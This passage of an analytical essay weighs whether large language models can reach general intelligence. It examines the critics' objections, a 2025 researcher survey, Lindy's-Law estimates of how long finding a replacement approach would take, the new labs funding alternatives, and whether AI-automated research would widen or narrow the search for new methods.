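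Defenders can answer that every one of these systems still has an LLM at its centre. Developers added the new methods but kept the old network design, the training on text and the chips. In the defenders' view, critics who predicted a dead end shouldn't count each extension of LLMs as a different approach.

It helps to list what the critics objected to and ask which objections still apply.

| Objection to LLMs | Leading systems in 2026 |
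|---|---|
| They write one token at a time | Generally still true |
| They learn only by imitating human text | No longer true |
| They can't search or check their work | No longer true, though checking is unreliable without clear feedback |
| Their parameters don't change with use | Generally still true |

Writing one token at a time now looks like the least serious objection, because the other changes brought large gains while models kept writing this way. A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that it sets a fixed limit. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) studies artificial languages in which distant symbols depend on each other. A model that predicts each symbol from only the most recent ones can get the overall pattern wrong. If it can also write reasoning notes, it can reproduce the language exactly with exponentially less memory, even though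 it still works one symbol at a time.

If "LLM" means only a text predictor, the critics were right, because making text predictors larger did not by itself produce the abilities that appeared after 2024. The broader approach, which starts with an LLM and adds other kinds of training and tools, has kept improving and may or may not reach general intelligence. However, this approach could be defined so broadly that no result would count against it. For example, if researchers added a separate world model and continual learning, and the LLM only translated the system's conclusions into English, calling the result a success for LLMs would be misleading.

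### What 475 researchers thought

The *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, includes a survey in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. People often cite this survey as evidence that most experts consider LLMs a dead end.

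The question asked about scaling up all current approaches, not only LLMs. Someone could have answered "unlikely" whether they expected LLMs to reach AGI with one or two new techniques or thought AGI needed an entirely different method. The 76% figure doesn't distinguish between these views.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a sample of 475 people, 53% of them from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. Academics may be less influenced by commercial interests, but they have less access to the largest models. The survey is good evidence of what this group believed in early 2025, but it predates nearly all the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believe now. The accompanying report listed continual learning, long-term planning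 and lasting memory of events among the missing abilities. Planning has since improved most clearly of the three.

### Tests that could still decide the matter

Continual learning would be fairly easy to test. An employer could give an AI system and a new human employee the same job for six months, let both keep notes, and forbid the developer to retrain the system. If Sutton is right, the person will improve steadily while the system soon levels off. The employer should also check whether the system has lost any earlier skills, since a network that keeps learning can overwrite them. Epoch's board-game benchmark is a small version of this test.

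Data efficiency is another open question. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, and LeCun's example has about 200,000 times as many tokens. Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Such a model would answer the criticism directly if it could match a teenager's reasoning, but none has come close.

Defenders of large language models can reply that a machine doesn't need to learn from as little data as a child to do the same work. This reply is good where data is plentiful or where a computer can generate and check problems. It is weaker for a rare disease with 40 known patients, or for a new research field in which nobody has written anything yet.

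Testing Marcus's and Chollet's arguments requires tasks whose whole format remains secret until the day of the test. ARC-AGI-3 kept most of its games secret but published examples, so developers knew what kind of game to expect. A fairer comparison would test models on several new formats at once and allow no second attempt after retraining. High scores on the first attempt would be strong evidence against both critics.

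Researchers could test LeCun's argument by having a robot try to tidy kitchens it has never seen. Several companies now build robot controllers from models trained on text, images and recorded movements. If one of these controllers worked reliably, LeCun might say that the images and movements had supplied the world model, while a defender of LLMs might say that an LLM had learned to use a robot. The two sides could avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand how much of the system has to come from an LLM.

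## How long a wrong turn would last

Suppose that LLMs can't reach general intelligence, even with the additions developers have made since 2024. Researchers would have to find another approach and develop it until it overtook LLMs. Scott Alexander argues in a May 2026 essay at Astral Codex Ten that this change might delay general intelligence very little.

### A rule for waiting

Alexander estimates the length of the search with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb Davidson distrusted, that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last comparable advance came a years ago, the rule puts the chance of waiting more than t further years at

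a / (a + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so the chance of waiting more than another nine years for something as revolutionary is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes within three years. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

The formula assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point between one advance and the next. If the next advance comes in three years, the whole gap will have been 12 years, and we are now three quarters of the way through it. The wait will be longer than three years only if we are still in the first three quarters of the gap, which has a 75% probability.

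Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains the rule with geysers. If one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and another erupted ten minutes ago, someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt again much sooner. Alexander recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says he doesn't know what the probability distribution behind it would mean for AI.

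We can't test the rule against past gaps, because it is right on average over any gap that has ended. On Alexander's list of landmarks, the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010 are 43 years apart. In 1977 the rule would have given a median wait of ten years, when the real wait was 33. In 2005 it would have given 38 years, when the real wait was five. Its estimates are too short in the first half of any gap and too long in the second half, so its average record is not evidence about AI.

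Some of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten objected that he was doing statistics with a single data point. One thought it strange that the estimate grows as time passes. If nothing comparable to the transformer appears by 2033, the estimated median wait will have risen from nine years to 16. Another reader replied by comparing the wait to a video game in which players fight enemies until one drops a rare item. The longer a player goes without finding the item, the rarer it probably is, so the expected wait should grow.

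The longer we go without a discovery, the less likely we may think one is to come soon, even if the underlying chance of success never changes. skybrian makes this point with radioactive decay in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose major AI discoveries come either every five years on average or every 50, and we think both are equally likely. At the start, the chance of a discovery within three years is 25%. After nine years without one, the slow rate is much more probable, and the chance of a discovery in the next three years is only 12%.

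But sometimes the expected time remaining gets shorter as you wait. If buses usually come every 20 minutes and you have waited 17, the next one is probably close. The reader who doubted the rule accepted it for cases of complete ignorance, but replied that AI isn't one, because we also know how far apart earlier innovations came.

### Which advance to count from

The estimate depends heavily on how big an advance the field needs. Alexander gives figures for the transformer and deep learning, and we can apply the same formula to other advances on his list.

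| The replacement must be as big an advance as | Years since | 25% chance within | Even chance within | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 9% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 44% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 75% |

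Someone who thinks continual learning is all LLMs lack might choose one of the first two rows, but someone who thinks the field was wrong to rely on neural networks at all would have to go back further than the last row.

The reader who doubted the rule also argued that AI innovations have been coming at shorter intervals, so the next wait may be shorter still. The gaps on Alexander's list do shrink, from 43 years to seven, five and two. But the list includes the human-feedback training behind chatbots in 2022 and omits the popularisation of backpropagation in 1986, which would split the longest gap into 19 and 24 years. People remember smaller steps when they are recent, so almost any such list seems to accelerate.

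Alexander treats the rule as an upper bound because he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and AI to speed up the work further. Both effects are plausible. But the rule predicts only when an advance as big as the transformer will arrive, and that advance may not be the one general intelligence needs. If it has a 50% chance of being the right one, the chance of finding the right one within three years falls from 25% to about 12.5%.

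### A few months of confusion

Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on the rule. He expects that if scaling stops working, there will be "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try proposals they already have, and that scaling will then resume where it left off.

This is much more optimistic than his own formula. Suppose LLMs stop improving in 2030. The formula gives a 31% chance that researchers will have found something comparable to the transformer by then, in which case there may be little delay. But it gives a 50% chance that they won't find it until after 2035, more than five years into the stall, and a 27% chance that they won't find it until after 2050.

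The two arguments are compatible only if the missing idea probably exists already. It might, because an idea's importance can go unrecognised at first. The transformer began as a method for translation, and few people in 2017 saw how much would come of it. If we assume a 40% chance that a laboratory already has the right proposal and would recognise it within a year, and apply the formula to the other 60%, the chance of a replacement within three years rises from 25% to 55%.

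The hard part of correcting a wrong turn may be recognising the right idea. Neural networks were among the available proposals when symbolic AI stalled, but they didn't look like the answer at the size people could afford. A laboratory that tries 30 ideas for a few weeks each could reject the right one because it needs a different kind of data or two years of tuning.

Reasoning models are the best precedent for a quick recovery, since they arrived in 2024 while people were arguing about whether larger training runs still produced worthwhile gains. But OpenAI built them by adding reinforcement learning to an LLM, so it didn't have to replace the LLM. Alexander also says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If he is right, the alternatives will still be underdeveloped when the laboratories need them.

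### From obscurity to success

Language models are the most encouraging example of how quickly an approach can advance once someone has found the idea. OpenAI published the first GPT model in 2018, when no AI system could pass an American eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, language models solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad to earn a gold medal. Most people in 2018 would have called that extremely unlikely, so it would be overconfident to say that a new approach couldn't advance as quickly.

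Other examples are much slower. Researchers had worked out the essentials of backpropagation by the early 1970s, but deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came about 40 years later, in 2012. LeCun published a plan for his alternative to LLMs in 2022, and in 2024 he guessed that reaching human-level AI this way would take at least another decade, probably much more.

These figures differ partly because they are measured from different starting points. Backpropagation's 40 years include decades of obscurity, while the seven years for language models begin just before the method took off. Even optimists can accept that getting from an approach's first paper to general intelligence takes much longer than seven years. They expect the last part to be quick, and some unfashionable approach may already have been through the slow part.

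The language-model example is also incomplete. If LLMs do lead to general intelligence, getting there from GPT-1 has already taken eight years and isn't over. If they don't, their rise shows how fast a method can improve, but not how long it takes to reach general intelligence.

### What carries over

A new approach would start with resources that LLMs didn't have in 2018. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and says most of that time was spent scaling up, which laboratories wouldn't have to repeat. But he also lists training on human feedback as a landmark from those years, and larger computers alone would not have produced it.

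If researchers switch to a new method, they can keep using existing chips that suit it. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company that wants to build AI without LLMs. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which companies also use for LLMs. This is good evidence about Silver's method but not about alternatives in general, because people tend to found companies around ideas that run on hardware they can buy. A method based on brain-like spikes might need new chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

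The value of existing data depends even more on the new method. One that learns from text could use the same collections as LLMs. A system that learns by acting needs a way to act, such as a simulation or a robot, and text is only a partial substitute.

Engineers would keep many of their skills. Companies developed tools for running programs on thousands of machines before deep learning needed them, and those tools would probably be useful again. But knowing which settings keep a transformer's training stable may not help much with a different design.

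Funding is the least certain factor in how long a wrong turn would last. Investors who had lost heavily on LLMs might leave AI altogether, as many did when the market for expert-system computers collapsed in the late 1980s. But a stall would also leave many chips idle, and researchers pursuing other approaches could rent them cheaply.

### How diversified the search is

Investors are already funding alternatives. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Three of the best-known laboratories have founders who doubt that today's methods are enough.

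| Company | Founder | What it is trying | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict simplified descriptions of a scene | $1.03 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever | Mostly secret | $7–8 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning in simulated environments | $1.1 billion |

AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, contrasts the company with start-ups that can release a product within months. He says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it "starts with fundamental research". AMI had a dozen researchers in March and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). In September one of its vice-presidents said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping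 a lot of secrets* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch article.

Scientific results so far are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that supported the aim of his method but found current world models brittle.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is further from the LLM approach. He calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel" in City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, and wants agents to make their own discoveries by trial and error. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company was still hiring its leadership in September, when it recruited six people it calls cofounders.

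SSI has the most money, but outsiders can't tell how different its approach is. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI had no product and expected to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) suggested that SSI's first release was close. If that release is a language model, SSI may be working on a variant of the present approach.

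Other researchers have left LLMs too. Louis Castricato told AP that after studying them for more than seven years, he began to feel he was "hitting a dead end" (*All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, started a company that is working on continual learning, according to The Decoder (*Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*).

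So lock-in isn't strong enough to keep well-known researchers from raising a first billion dollars. We can't tell from this whether less famous people with stranger ideas could raise anything. The sums are also small compared with what the leading companies raise. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round was worth up to $40 billion, more than all 29 laboratories raised together. Some of the 29 aren't looking for an alternative either. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, sells a tool for customising existing models.

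The alternatives also have a lot in common. LeCun, Sutskever and Silver all made their names in deep learning, and Nvidia has invested in all three of their companies. Their work gives the field a fairly good fallback if LLMs are the wrong kind of neural network, but it would help much less if deep learning itself is the mistake.

Suppose each of three programmes has a 10% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose all three rely on an assumption that has only a 20% chance of being true, and each would succeed half the time if it were. Each programme still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 17.5%.

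### Whether AI would widen the search

An AI approach that turns out to be a dead end could still help researchers find its replacement sooner. For example, an LLM that can't learn from experience might write the code to test a system that can.

AI companies report rapid progress in automating research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities and, according to Help Net Security, had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

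An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description of a system that needs people to choose the problem.

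Faster engineering would shorten only part of the search. If half of the work of finding a new approach is engineering, and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole search takes 55% as long, so a nine-year search takes about five years. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to improve the choice of ideas or speed up large experiments.

Making engineering easier particularly helps neglected methods, because their supporters often have to write their own software. In the earlier example of lock-in, five researchers needed 20 years to make a new method perform as well as the standard one. If AI made them ten times as productive, they would need two years. But the people working on the standard method would have the same help, so it would also improve faster, and the smaller group might never catch up.

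In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) worries about this in science generally. He argues that AI makes existing frameworks more productive, so scientists give up more when they leave one. He says that the overwhelming majority of AI work in science reinforces current frameworks, but offers no measurements to support this.

He also gives reasons for hope. The text that models learn from includes abandoned ideas and records of failure, and AI has no career or grant to protect. His main example of a return to an abandoned idea is the engineer Haithem Taha's theory of how wings produce lift. Taha developed it from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight had never applied to lift, and he spent years studying the history of mechanics before he saw the connection. An AI system could compare thousands of forgotten methods with current problems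 much faster.

It is less clear that AI would take the forgotten methods seriously. Models learn from text in which popular methods appear more often and get more praise, and developers reward the models for results that people or benchmarks rate highly. Models could therefore pick up researchers' preferences even without the same career incentives.

Studies of how scientists use AI give some support to the worry. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but together they covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower. The narrowing is small, and scientists with plenty of data may be more likely both to use AI and to choose similar topics. Most of the papers also predate AI systems that can carry out research themselves.

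AI-generated ideas can be repetitive too. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had an LLM propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic remained. Expert reviewers rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. But in a follow-up study, after other researchers carried out the projects, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. Newer models may do better, but running more copies of a model won't necessarily produce more kinds of idea.

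A company could use its automated researchers to retest abandoned learning methods on modern hardware, or to make the next LLM slightly better. Improving the LLM usually brings a return sooner. To judge whether AI is widening the range of methods being explored, we would need to know how much of the automated work goes into alternatives to LLMs. Outsiders can't work that out from Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's research intern.
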